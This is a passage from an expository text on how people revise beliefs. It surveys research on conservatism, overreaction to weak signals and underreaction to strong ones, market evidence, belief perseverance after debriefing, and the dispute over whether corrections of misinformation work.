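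He also separates what to believe from how to spend one's time. Nobody can examine everything with equal care, and scientists spend much more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on those that fit it. That seems sensible, since an unexpected result is more likely to reveal something new. The same habit seems reasonable in other people too, although a well-tested scientific theory may deserve more protection than one person's opinion.

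Kelly concludes that people who don't know they examine evidence unequally can be reasonable in holding the beliefs that result. He compares them with someone whose only source of information about a man named Leopold passes on every unflattering story and holds back the rest. The listener's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until the listener learns that the stories were selected, and then it has to change. In the same way, people who know about belief polarization should be less confident of their long-held views, even if they now weigh their evidence correctly, because those views have probably shaped what evidence they have.

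The comparison with Leopold is weaker than it looks. The listener can't know what the informant left out, but people can often tell that they spent an hour on one study and a minute on another. Even if they have never heard of polarization, they can realise that they never looked for problems with the study they liked. Kelly accepts that intuitions are less firm here than in Leopold's case, because the bias comes from the person and is partly under their control.

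The rule that revisions should be unpredictable gives another reason for Kelly's advice. Suppose Helen is 60% confident of deterrence and expects to read two equally strong findings, one on each side. If she looks for other explanations only of the unwelcome finding, the welcome one will multiply her odds by 4 and the unwelcome one will divide them by 1.6, raising her confidence to 79%. If she knows her own habits, she can predict this rise before she reads anything, so she shouldn't accept it at face value. She could look for other explanations of the welcome finding too. If she has no time, she can assume that doing so would have weakened it as much as the unwelcome one, which leaves her at 60%.

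## Whether people revise too little or too much

People can recognise which side a piece of evidence favours and still change their minds by the wrong amount. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then say how confident they are that this is the mostly red bag.

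Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and each blue chip 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The other four red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 97%. Most people estimate between 70% and 80%.

In *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, the psychologist Ward Edwards called this shortfall conservatism. He had first found it in a much harder task, with four hypotheses, 12 possible observations and a display of 48 probabilities. No participant came close to the certainty the evidence justified. He then tried the simplest task he could find, the one with the chips, and people were still conservative, though less so.

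Edwards considered several explanations for why people are conservative, meaning that they revise their beliefs too little. One was that people avoid answers near 100% because the scale ends there, but participants who gave odds, which have no upper limit, were only somewhat less conservative. Another was that people distrust the probabilities researchers give them, but participants in an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale were still conservative when they chose their own figures for how probable each observation was under each hypothesis.

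*Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a chapter first published in 1968, concludes that people judge each chip about right but combine the chips badly. They need roughly two to five observations to change their minds as much as one should. For the 12 chips, that would mean answers between 66% and 84%. Edwards wanted people to judge how strongly each report bore on each hypothesis and a computer to combine their judgements.

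But he also found that participants usually became too confident when the evidence was nearly worthless. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, likewise found that conservatism weakened as each item of evidence became less informative. Most later experiments used stronger evidence.

### Separating the evidence from the prior

In 1980 the economist David Grether used a regression that separates two possible mistakes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, and the regression then gives each part its own weight:

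log(posterior odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has c = 1 and d = 1. A c below 1 is called underinference, and a c above 1 is called overinference. If d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to how probable the claim was beforehand, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. An answer of 75% in the chip experiment implies a c of about a third. We can't estimate d from that answer, because the coin toss made the prior odds even, so the logarithm that d multiplies is zero.

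To see how the two weights interact, suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a pipe is leaking, and her only evidence comes from the plumber's camera, with a likelihood ratio of 6.

| c | d | Ruth's credence after the camera |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% |

With c = 1 and d = 0.5, Ruth gives the camera reading the right weight but is still too confident, because she gives only half the proper weight to the fact that most damp patches have other causes. When both weights are 0.5, the two mistakes nearly cancel, and anyone who saw only her final answer would think she had reasoned well. Researchers therefore need many answers, with different priors, to estimate c and d separately.

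Base-rate neglect can make people less confident after they receive supporting evidence. Suppose someone is 90% confident, has a d of 0.5 and receives a supporting signal with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their odds of 9 to 1 shrink to the square root, 3 to 1, before the signal doubles them, so they end up at 86%. If similar signals keep coming, their confidence will settle at 80%, although Bayes' rule would take it towards certainty. In *Base-Rate Neglect*, Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) conclude that people who neglect base rates can overreact to each new item while holding beliefs that are, on average, too moderate.

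### Weak and strong signals

When the survey *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) came out, underinference, or revising beliefs too little, seemed to be the normal result. But nearly all of the evidence came from fairly strong signals. In the simplest experiments it covered, people saw a single chip or card, which was at least 60% likely to point to the right answer.

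Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, repeated the experiment with a much wider range of signal strengths. They told 500 people about two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants gave the chance that it came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the chances awkward to calculate. The researchers varied the mix of suits to create 16 signal strengths, from cards that pointed to the right deck 50.5% of the time to cards that did so 95% of the time. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

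Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and stronger signals moved people further, but the differences were too small. Augenblick and colleagues measured strength as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and fitted this curve to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Because the decks were equally likely, the right credence is the same as the card's accuracy. The weight in the table is Grether's c.

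| Accuracy of the card | Credence on the fitted curve | Weight on the signal |
|--|--|--|
| 51% | 51.9% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56.5% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 68.5% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 75.5% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 88.1% | 0.7 |

The curve crosses from overinference to underinference at an accuracy of 64%. In a 2021 draft of the same work, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found clear overinference below 60%, clear underinference from two-thirds upwards and little error in between. The overinference is large as a proportion but small in percentage points. Someone who sees a 55% card ends up 1.5 points too confident, while someone who sees a 95% card ends up 7 points less confident than they should be.

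When the two decks were identical, so that the card gave no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. This suggests that the results did not come from a preference for moving at least a little after seeing any card. A follow-up experiment with another 500 people added decks, which lowered the prior for the green deck to a third or a quarter. The pattern was the same, with the crossing point at 68%. Base-rate neglect was modest and appeared only with strong signals.

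For a more natural test than one using decks of 1,665 cards, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after it made or missed a shot. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence than one early on, so the researchers used a calculator based on past games to determine how much each shot should change the estimate. Fans gave shots in the first quarter about 1.6 times the proper weight and shots in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of it. They switched from overreacting to underreacting in the third quarter.

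### Knowing the direction but not the size

Augenblick and colleagues attribute the pattern to people finding it easier to tell which direction news should move a belief than how far. A good poll raises a candidate's chances, but few voters could say by how much. A voter with no idea of the size can only react as they would to an average piece of good news, so they will overreact if the poll is weaker evidence than average and underreact if it is stronger.

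Most people have a rough idea of the size, so they settle between their own estimate and the average. They move closer to the average when their estimate is rougher. In the model behind the fitted curve, the exponent is the share of the variation in people's estimates that reflects real differences between signals rather than error. An exponent of 0.76 means that about a quarter of the variation is error.

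Moving an estimate towards the average is sensible for someone who knows it is rough, as the statistical office did when it got 6% from an unreliable survey and published 4%. But the participants with the cards had all the figures they needed and could have removed the error with a few minutes on a calculator. The basketball fans had no such figures, and their exponent was only 0.41, although a basketball game is also more complicated to judge than a deck of cards.

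If the explanation is right, people with rougher estimates should show the pattern more strongly, and they did. The effect was larger for people whose weights varied a lot from question to question and for those who scored poorly on a short reasoning test. It was also larger in the early rounds, before people had practised. It seemed larger for those who felt less certain of their answers, but this result fell just short of statistical significance.

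The explanation doesn't cover every kind of news. If people aren't sure which way a signal points, they will tend to stay close to their initial beliefs, and they will ignore some very weak signals. Both responses would produce underinference.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, suggest a different reason for departing from Bayes' rule. Under the rule, only the ratio of a signal's probabilities under the two hypotheses matters, so a signal with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 counts as much as one with 0.06 and 0.02. Noor and Yang drop this requirement and keep the rule's other properties. They show that a person who updates this way behaves like a Bayesian who is unsure how the signals come about. Some apparent mistakes might then be reasonable doubts about the source. A participant who suspects that the experimenter is hiding something has a reason to stop short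 of 95%.

### One striking signal and many dull ones

A single card leaves out the problem that Edwards thought most important, which was combining evidence. In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished between the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and its weight, meaning how much data or credibility lies behind it. They argued that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. (Augenblick and colleagues use "strength" for the whole likelihood ratio, which depends on both.)

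Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and someone has to judge which side. Three heads in three tosses and 10 heads in 17 tosses are equally good evidence for heads, because in both cases there are three more heads than tails. Either result should make the person 77% confident that the coin favors heads. But three out of three looks more impressive than 10 out of 17, and people are more confident after seeing three out of three.

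Augenblick and colleagues likewise found that participants reacted less to several cards than to one card with the same combined likelihood ratio. The reduction was about the same whatever the strength of the evidence.

This helps explain people's answers in Edwards's chip problem. Each chip is 70% accurate, and people underinfer only slightly from signals of that accuracy. Applying the fitted curve to one chip at a time gives 96%, almost the right answer, and applying it to all 12 chips as a single strong signal gives 90%. People usually answer 70–80%, which is lower than both, so most of the shortfall probably comes from how they combine the chips, as Edwards thought. The comparison is rough, since the curve comes from different people doing a different task.

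The results are less encouraging for his plan to have people judge each item and a computer combine the judgments. Ten independent signals that are each 55% accurate and all point the same way justify a credence of 88%. If people overrate each signal as much as the curve predicts, the computer will multiply their errors and give 93%.

### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how confident people should have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing this. It is based on the principle that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, also be learning a lot.

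Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence. Uncertainty is the credence multiplied by one minus the credence, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, Sam is about to watch two tosses of a fair coin. He initially thinks there is a 25% chance that both will be heads.

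| Tosses | Sam's credence | Movement |
|--|--|--|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. Sam's uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero.

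If Sam overreacted to a first head and went to 70%, the average movement would rise to 0.28, nearly 50% more than it should be. If he went only to 35%, it would fall to 0.17.

The equality follows from the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. When a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

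The person already knows p, and for a Bayesian the difference p − q averages zero, so the whole expression averages zero too. The formula also shows that the test detects excessive movement when credences tend to drift back towards 50%, as they do when people repeatedly revise too far and then have to reverse.

A single series is usually weak evidence, since Sam's movement was 0.3125 half the time without any mistake, but very large movement can be enough. A Bayesian who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer has an expected movement of 0.25. Because movement can't be negative, it can exceed 20 times that amount, or 5, at most 5% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin show that the 5% limit still holds for a threshold of 2.69.

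The test can also miss people who ignore news entirely, even though it can detect people who react too little to it. If Sam ignored the first toss and looked only at the final result, his average movement would again be exactly 0.1875, and he would look like a Bayesian who had received no news until the end.

### Betting and financial markets

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a panel of geopolitical forecasters, movement in the forecasters' beliefs exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. They also applied it to prices from Betfair, a betting exchange where customers bet against one another. Such prices can be read as probabilities. A bet that costs $1 and pays $4, for example, implies a probability of about 25%. In the Betfair prices, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal.

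Augenblick and colleagues returned to the betting data and divided each game by time. They used more than 5 million transactions on about 260,000 games of soccer, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football. In all five sports, prices moved too much early on, when a goal or basket had little effect on the likely result, and generally too little towards the end, when the effect was large. In basketball, the shift came around the end of the third quarter, as it had with the fans. Market prices can look reasonable on average because these opposite errors offset each other.

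The same happened in a much larger market. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, are in effect bets on where the index will be on a given date. Augenblick and colleagues used prices from 1996 to 2018 to work out the probability that the options market implied for each of ten ranges of return. Months before the date, these probabilities moved back and forth while uncertainty fell almost not at all. In the last ten days or so, they moved too little given what traders were learning.

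This makes it harder to attribute the laboratory results to bored volunteers, because traders lose money if they react badly. But the market data can't show why prices moved, since base-rate neglect, for example, also produces too much movement. The researchers also had to use the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the news. Prices depend on attitudes to risk as well as on beliefs, although adjusting for this made little difference.

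### More than two possibilities

Most of these experiments asked people to choose between two possibilities. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) varied the number from two to 11, again using bags of coloured balls. People generally underreacted when there were two equally likely bags, but with three, most overreacted at every signal strength tested. The overreaction grew with each increase in the number of bags.

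They give the example of an investor who sees a share price rise. If the company is either good, with a 70% chance of a rise in any period, or bad, with a 30% chance, the investor should go from 50% to 70% confident that it is good. If there are also three middling types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely at first, the rise should increase the investor's confidence in the best type only from 20% to 28%. But the best type fits a rise most closely, so it attracts the investor's attention and the investor gives it too much credence.

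Ba and colleagues combine this narrowing of attention with a general imprecision in processing information, which makes people react too little. The imprecision has the larger effect when there are two possibilities, and the narrowed attention has the larger effect when there are more. Narrowed attention can also make people react too strongly to weak signals when there are only two possibilities, so the card results alone don't establish that uncertainty about size is the cause.

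They also found that people overreacted to surprising signals and underreacted to expected ones, and sometimes became less confident after a signal in favour of what they already thought likely. This seems to contradict confirmatory bias, which makes people too attached to their first view, but the design of the experiment may explain the difference. A coloured ball is hard to misread, and the experimenter had told participants the prior, whereas people probably hold on more tightly to one they reached themselves. Base-rate neglect would produce the same pattern. If someone told to start at 80% gives that figure only half its proper weight, a contrary signal with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 will take them to 46% instead of 63%.

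### Inferring a cause and forecasting a result

People may react differently to the same news depending on what they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 participants about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with large random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the chance that the firm was good. In another part of the experiment, they saw the same growth figure and forecast the next month's growth.

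The two answers should be the same number, because a firm with a 62% chance of being good has expected growth of 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 0, or 62. The instructions gave this formula, and participants had to pass a test on it before starting. The table shows how far they moved from their starting point, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Underreacted | Overreacted | Average change |
|--|--|--|--|
| Chance that the firm is good | 61% | 24% | 14.3 |
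| Forecast of next month's growth | 40% | 54% | 32.7 |
| Bayes' rule | – | – | 23.3 |

The gap hardly changed when participants could see their own answer about the firm while making the forecast, so it didn't seem to come from mistakes in arithmetic. Participants used different shortcuts for the two tasks. When they judged the firm, 30% of their answers repeated the prior. In the forecasts this fell to 22%, while 20% were exactly 100 after good news or 0 after bad news, as if the news had settled which kind of firm it was. Another 12% repeated the latest growth figure.

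Repeating the figure as a forecast can be a large mistake. In the noisiest version, growth of 100 in one month should make someone only 62% confident that the firm is good, so they should forecast 62. Fan and colleagues found that the gap was just as large in a version with no trend to continue, where the outcome was 100 for every good firm and 0 for every bad one, so an expectation that trends will continue does not seem to explain it.

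The gap between the forecasts and the judgements about firms is better supported than the overreaction. After the researchers removed forecasts that fell outside the range from 0 to 100 or moved in the wrong direction, the remaining forecasts no longer overreacted on average, but they still moved further than the judgements about firms. The same was true when the news was only that the price had gone up or down.

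Fan and colleagues suggest that people choose a shortcut partly because a number they see resembles the answer they must give. A growth figure looks like a growth forecast but not a probability. The researchers also found less overreaction when people estimated growth in an earlier month. The summary of the version published in *Econometrica* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2026) mentions only the resemblance.

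### Neglected features

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, try to explain these results with a single account. How far a signal should move a belief depends on several features of the situation, such as, in a forecast, how long the effect of a shock lasts and how far ahead the forecast is. In their account, people start with a typical reaction, learned from experience, and adjust it only for the features they notice.

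If people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as with the cards. Neglecting several features can break this pattern, because ignoring one can make people too sensitive to another. Suppose the value of a film review depends on how enthusiastic it is and how similar the critic's taste is to the reader's. A reader who assumes that all critics have fairly similar tastes to their own will overreact to both a mildly favourable review and a glowing one from a critic whose tastes are very different.

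Bastianello and Imas report experiments that support the model. But the model can fit many results, so its value depends on whether researchers can predict which features people will neglect.

An average can also describe few of the people in it. In the experiment with firms, participants usually underreacted, but about a quarter of their judgements were overreactions. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, found every updating bias he tested for in some participants, but people varied widely in which biases they had. Optimism, pessimism and mistaken ideas about runs of luck were among the most important.

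### Reacting to weak news and strong news

A first reaction to weak news will usually be somewhat too strong. One poll or one day's share prices should hardly change anyone's mind, and overrating a single item by a third does little harm, but doing so repeatedly does more. If people give each day's small news 1.3 times its proper weight, the squared movement in their beliefs will be about 1.7 times what it should be, and someone who trades or changes plans at each turn will be worse off. People also seem to seek out too much weak news. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

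People's first reaction to strong news about a simple question is usually too weak. After a test that is right 95% of the time, someone who started at 50% should move to odds of 19 to 1, but a typical participant would move only to about 7 to 1, or 88%. If they needed to be 90% confident before acting, they would wait for an unnecessary second test. If Ruth reacted to her meter, her damp patch and her camera as people did to the cards, she would finish at 57% instead of 69%, and might put off opening the wall.

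The advice to trust strong news more needs care when there are many possible explanations or when the question is what will happen next. A company's excellent results may be strong evidence that it is well run, and investors may be too slow to believe this even as they expect too much of next year's profits. Someone unsure which mistake they are making can estimate the likelihood ratio by asking how much more often they would see such results from a well-run company than from a badly run one. They can then work out on paper the odds that the company is well run, starting from how common well-run companies are.

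## Beliefs that outlast the withdrawal of their evidence

How far a belief should move usually depends on how reliable the evidence is, which people often have to guess. But people who learn that their only evidence for a belief was fictitious should simply go back to what they thought before they received it. Belief perseverance is psychologists' term for keeping a belief after the evidence for it has been withdrawn.

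### Made-up test scores

The best-known experiments are in Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975). Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The experimenter then told each participant that she had done better than the average student, worse, or about the same. The researchers had assigned these results at random beforehand.

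The experimenter then debriefed some participants, telling them that the result was false and how the researchers had chosen it. They understood and accepted this. But those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher and predicted better future performance than those who had been told they did badly.

Ross and colleagues ran two experiments with 204 female students in all. In one, observers watched the test and overheard the debriefing. Afterwards, they too still judged the participant's ability by the false result. Their own ability wasn't being tested, so the effect can't come only from people's wish to think well of themselves.

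### Two firefighters

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, chose the question of whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, which participants had little reason to care about. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, along with each man's answers to five dilemmas that offered a risky option and a cautious one. Half the students read that the successful man chose the risky options, and the other half read that he chose the cautious ones.

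In the first experiment, all of these students then wrote a page explaining the link they had found. The researchers told two-thirds of them that the evidence was fictitious, that other students had read the opposite, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship. In the second experiment, only some of the students wrote an explanation. At the end, everyone estimated the percentage of risky choices that successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. The table shows the estimate for successful firefighters minus the estimate for unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means the students associated risk-taking with success.

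| | Successful man took risks | Successful man was cautious | Gap |
|--|--|--|--|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| Explanation, no debriefing | 51.8 | −14.2 | 66.0 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 36.0 | −1.3 | 37.3 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
| No explanation, no debriefing | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
| No explanation, debriefing | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

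Between half and two-thirds of the gap remained after the debriefing, whereas a fully effective debriefing would have left almost none. Ten students who had read about neither outcome averaged 25.5, so people tend to favour risk-taking slightly to begin with.

Anderson and colleagues wrote that beliefs in the first experiment survived "virtually intact", which seems too strong, because the gap on this question fell by 43%. The fall in a combined score from three measures was not statistically significant, but with groups of 10 and 20 students, the test could have missed a real change. In the second experiment, the debriefing clearly weakened the beliefs of students who had written no explanation.

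### Why the belief remains

Anderson and colleagues think that people explain what they have learned, and that the explanation then no longer depends on the evidence. Many students who had read about a successful risk-taker described a man who went into a fire to save people while his timid colleague stood by. Others described a man who weighed the dangers while his colleague rushed in and put lives at risk. Either story seems plausible without the two made-up cases. Similarly, a scientist who has explained why early humans might have settled in a region may still think it likely that they did, even after the fossils that suggested it turn out to be worthless as evidence.

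The second experiment supports this account, because students who had written an explanation kept more of their belief. The difference was significant in the combined score, but not on the question in the table. The content of the explanations seemed to matter too. In the first experiment, students who gave a general reason for the link kept more of their belief than those who only restated which man had chosen the risky options. The correlation in the second experiment was in the same direction but was not significant.

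Daniel Wegner and colleagues objected in 1985 that denying a claim also conveys it. To understand that she did not really do well, a participant has to think of herself doing well. Wegner's team found that results influenced even people who had been told before the task that the results would be false. If the objection is right, the earlier experiments may have measured a side effect of denials rather than an attachment to old beliefs.

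The objection fits the suicide-note experiment better than the firefighter experiment. Students in the firefighter experiment learned that some booklets suggested one relationship and some the opposite, so the denial conveyed both claims. Their opinions still followed the booklet they had read. The objection also doesn't explain why writing an explanation made a difference, since students who wrote one and students who didn't both received a denial. Explanation and the cause Wegner proposed could both contribute to the effect, and Wegner's may matter more when a correction repeats a single false claim.

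### How well the effect has held up

Later researchers have also found perseverance with larger samples. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, repeated the firefighter experiment with 366 people, who read a made-up research summary and two case studies in favour of risk-taking. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no relationship, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. After the researchers told participants that the study had never taken place, the average fell to 5.10, so about 65% of the shift remained. Nobody read a version in favour of caution, so some of the shift could have come from thinking about the question. But the share that remained is close to what Anderson and colleagues found.

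False information about oneself can have lasting effects too. In six studies, Miketta and Friese (2019, *Debriefed but still troubled?*) gave people false feedback about their intelligence, attractiveness or likability. Debriefings in writing or in person reduced the harm to participants' well-being but did not remove it, and some emotional effects lasted two weeks or longer.

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, studied whether false memories persist after people are told they were misinformed. In their first study, 373 students watched a 45-second video in which a thief stole a wallet while a woman in a grey jacket shouted at the victim. Some of the students then answered questions that mentioned a red jacket and a stolen camera. The researchers later told these students that some of what they had read was false. About five days later, 75% of those who had accepted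 the red jacket still remembered it as red, and 63% of those who had accepted the camera still remembered a camera. But the students had become less confident of their answers.

People can also keep a false memory after they stop believing it. In one experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, an interviewer led people to remember a childhood hot air balloon ride that had never happened. After the debriefing, more than half of those who had formed the memory gave it up. Another 38% no longer believed the ride had happened but could still picture it, and one person still believed it had.

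### The warehouse fire

News reports often turn out to be wrong after readers have used them to make sense of an event. In 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet. A later message said that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered open questions, such as what could have caused the explosions. Many mentioned the flammable materials, even though they knew about the correction.

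This is the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information in their reasoning after a correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the usual task as a series of 10 to 15 messages, with the false one early on. The effect is closely related to belief perseverance. In belief perseverance experiments, such as the one with the firefighters, researchers ask about a general opinion that people formed from false evidence, whereas with the warehouse they look for the false statement itself in people's answers.

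*Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* outlines two explanations. One is that people remember the false message when they answer but not its correction. The other is that they build a mental model of the event, a connected account of what led to what, and may leave the flammable materials in it because nothing else in it explains the fire. Asking people about the correction directly doesn't show which explanation is right, because someone can recall it when asked and still not think of it while explaining the explosions.

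The effect also depends a lot on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, 65% of people who read a plain correction to the warehouse story acknowledged the correction and still used the false information at least once. For a story about a van crash, the figure was 22%, and most readers remembered the correction and never used the false information. Evidence about impressions of people is also mixed, according to *Did he or didn’t he?*. One possible reason is that these experiments often list unrelated facts about a person, so a false one doesn't help explain the others.

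### How much corrections achieve

A correction can reduce a false belief without removing it, so researchers need to measure two effects. The correction effect is the difference between people's beliefs after the misinformation and after the correction. The persistence effect is the difference between their beliefs after the correction and what they would have believed if they had never seen the misinformation.

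In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science. They wrote in the abstract that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". The average effect was originally d = 0.19, and fell to 0.11 after they fixed mistakes in the data. Neither figure was significantly different from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to the way the analysis combined 245 effects from 75 studies. Chan and Albarracin had counted correction effects as positive and persistence effects as negative, and then averaged them all together. Chan and Albarracin gave the separate figures in an earlier response to a blog post:

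| | Average effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|--|--|--|
| Correction | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Persistence, counted as negative | −0.34 | −0.55 to −0.12 |
| Both together | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |

The blog post, *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), compares the method to judging a diet. Someone who wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5 has succeeded by 5 pounds and fallen short by 5. The average of +5 and −5 is zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that the diet did nothing.

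In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined figure as a measure of whether a correction outweighs the misinformation that remains. They mainly wanted to learn which conditions make corrections work better, and combining the two effects gave them more data because only 28% of the experiments reported both. They also found signs of opposite publication biases. Researchers who study correction seem to leave out results where it failed, while those who study persistence seem to leave out results where little of the false belief remained.

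These may be good reasons to analyse the two effects together, but the average still doesn't show whether corrections work. An average of zero could mean that corrections remove half of the false belief. Opposite biases also cancel out only if they are about equally large. Butler and colleagues are therefore right that the data show an effect of correction, and Chan and Albarracin are right that much of the misinformation's influence remains. If the two separate figures came from the same experiments, corrections would have undone 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.34), or a little over half, of the misinformation's effect. This is a rough estimate, because most experiments measured only one of the two effects. Simmons warns against relying on even the separate averages, because the studies differ so much.

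The two sides also disagree about how others have understood the 2023 article. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that took it to show that corrections have little or no effect on science misinformation. Chan and Albarracín accepted only six. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code, but found that the effect became significant with other methods of meta-analysis.

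An earlier 2017 meta-analysis by Chan, Albarracin and others found much larger correction effects, with d between 1.14 and 1.33. One likely reason is that many experiments use false stories that participants have never heard, whereas people often already have opinions about vaccines or the climate. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may be 60% less effective for real-world misinformation than for claims that researchers make up.

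### When it is reasonable to keep some of the belief

People should sometimes keep part of a belief because the retraction itself may be wrong. Suppose a reader starts out 10% confident that flammable materials in the closet caused the fire, and a news report raises this to 80%. The newspaper then says that it had no basis for the report. If the reader is 90% confident that this retraction is right, their credence should be

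0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%

and if they are only 60% confident in the retraction, it should be 38%. In general, the share of the original shift that should remain equals the chance that the retraction is wrong. By this standard, Siebert and Siebert's participants would have needed to think there was about a 65% chance that the study had really taken place. (The comparison is rough, because the scale measured opinions rather than credences.)

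Participants have some reason for suspicion, since the person correcting them has just admitted to lying. Greenspan and Loftus note that participants may take the debriefing for another deception. Anderson and colleagues asked about this at the end of their experiments, and nobody expressed any doubt about the debriefing. Several students worried instead about the group that had read the opposite story. One thought that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

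A retraction also differs from a denial. If the newspaper says that it had no basis for its report, the reader should go back towards 10%. If it says that the closet was empty, the reader should go below 10%, because an empty closet wouldn't have started the fire. A reader who is 90% confident in that denial should end up at about 8%, so going back to 10% is too small a revision.

Anderson and colleagues suggest another reason to keep some of the belief. False evidence may lead people to think of a real cause they had overlooked, or to remember real cases that support the same conclusion. A student who had never considered how often firefighters must act quickly learns something by doing so, even though the two men were fictitious.

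This can justify one student's change of mind, but the two groups can't both be right, since risk-taking can't be both more and less useful than they had first thought. The students also knew that others had read the opposite story. They could have asked what they would have written if they had received that booklet, and weighed those reasons fairly. Like Helen, who looked for other explanations only when the evidence was unwelcome, a student who thinks up reasons for only one side should expect to become too confident in it.

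The students in Greenspan and Loftus's first study had a better excuse for repeating the misinformation, because the usual debriefing told them that they had received some but apparently not which details were false. Someone who remembers a red jacket can reasonably become less sure of it and still answer "red" because they have no better answer. Similarly, a person who has to say what could have caused the warehouse explosions, and knows of no other cause, may mention the gas without believing that it was there.

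People also forget where their beliefs came from. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that nobody can keep track of their reasons for everything they believe, so it can be reasonable to keep a belief after forgetting its basis. He thought people should give up a belief once they realise they had only bad reasons for it. His argument defends someone who hears about a retraction years later and doesn't connect it with their opinion, but it does less to defend students who read the false evidence a few minutes before learning it was false.

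### Corrections that work better

Explaining belief perseverance to people seems to reduce it. Ross and colleagues gave some participants a "process debriefing", which discussed how a false impression can outlast the evidence for it. This generally removed their mistaken views of their own ability. Siebert and Siebert tested a similar warning and two methods based on arguments for the opposite view. They included only the 251 people whose opinions were still shifted after the retraction.

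| After the retraction, participants | Opinion at the start | After the false study | At the end |
|--|--|--|--|
| Did an unrelated task | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.25 |
| Read about belief perseverance | 3.97 | 5.83 | 4.73 |
| Wrote three arguments for the opposite view | 4.01 | 5.70 | 4.78 |
| Read three arguments for the opposite view | 3.99 | 5.60 | 3.87 |

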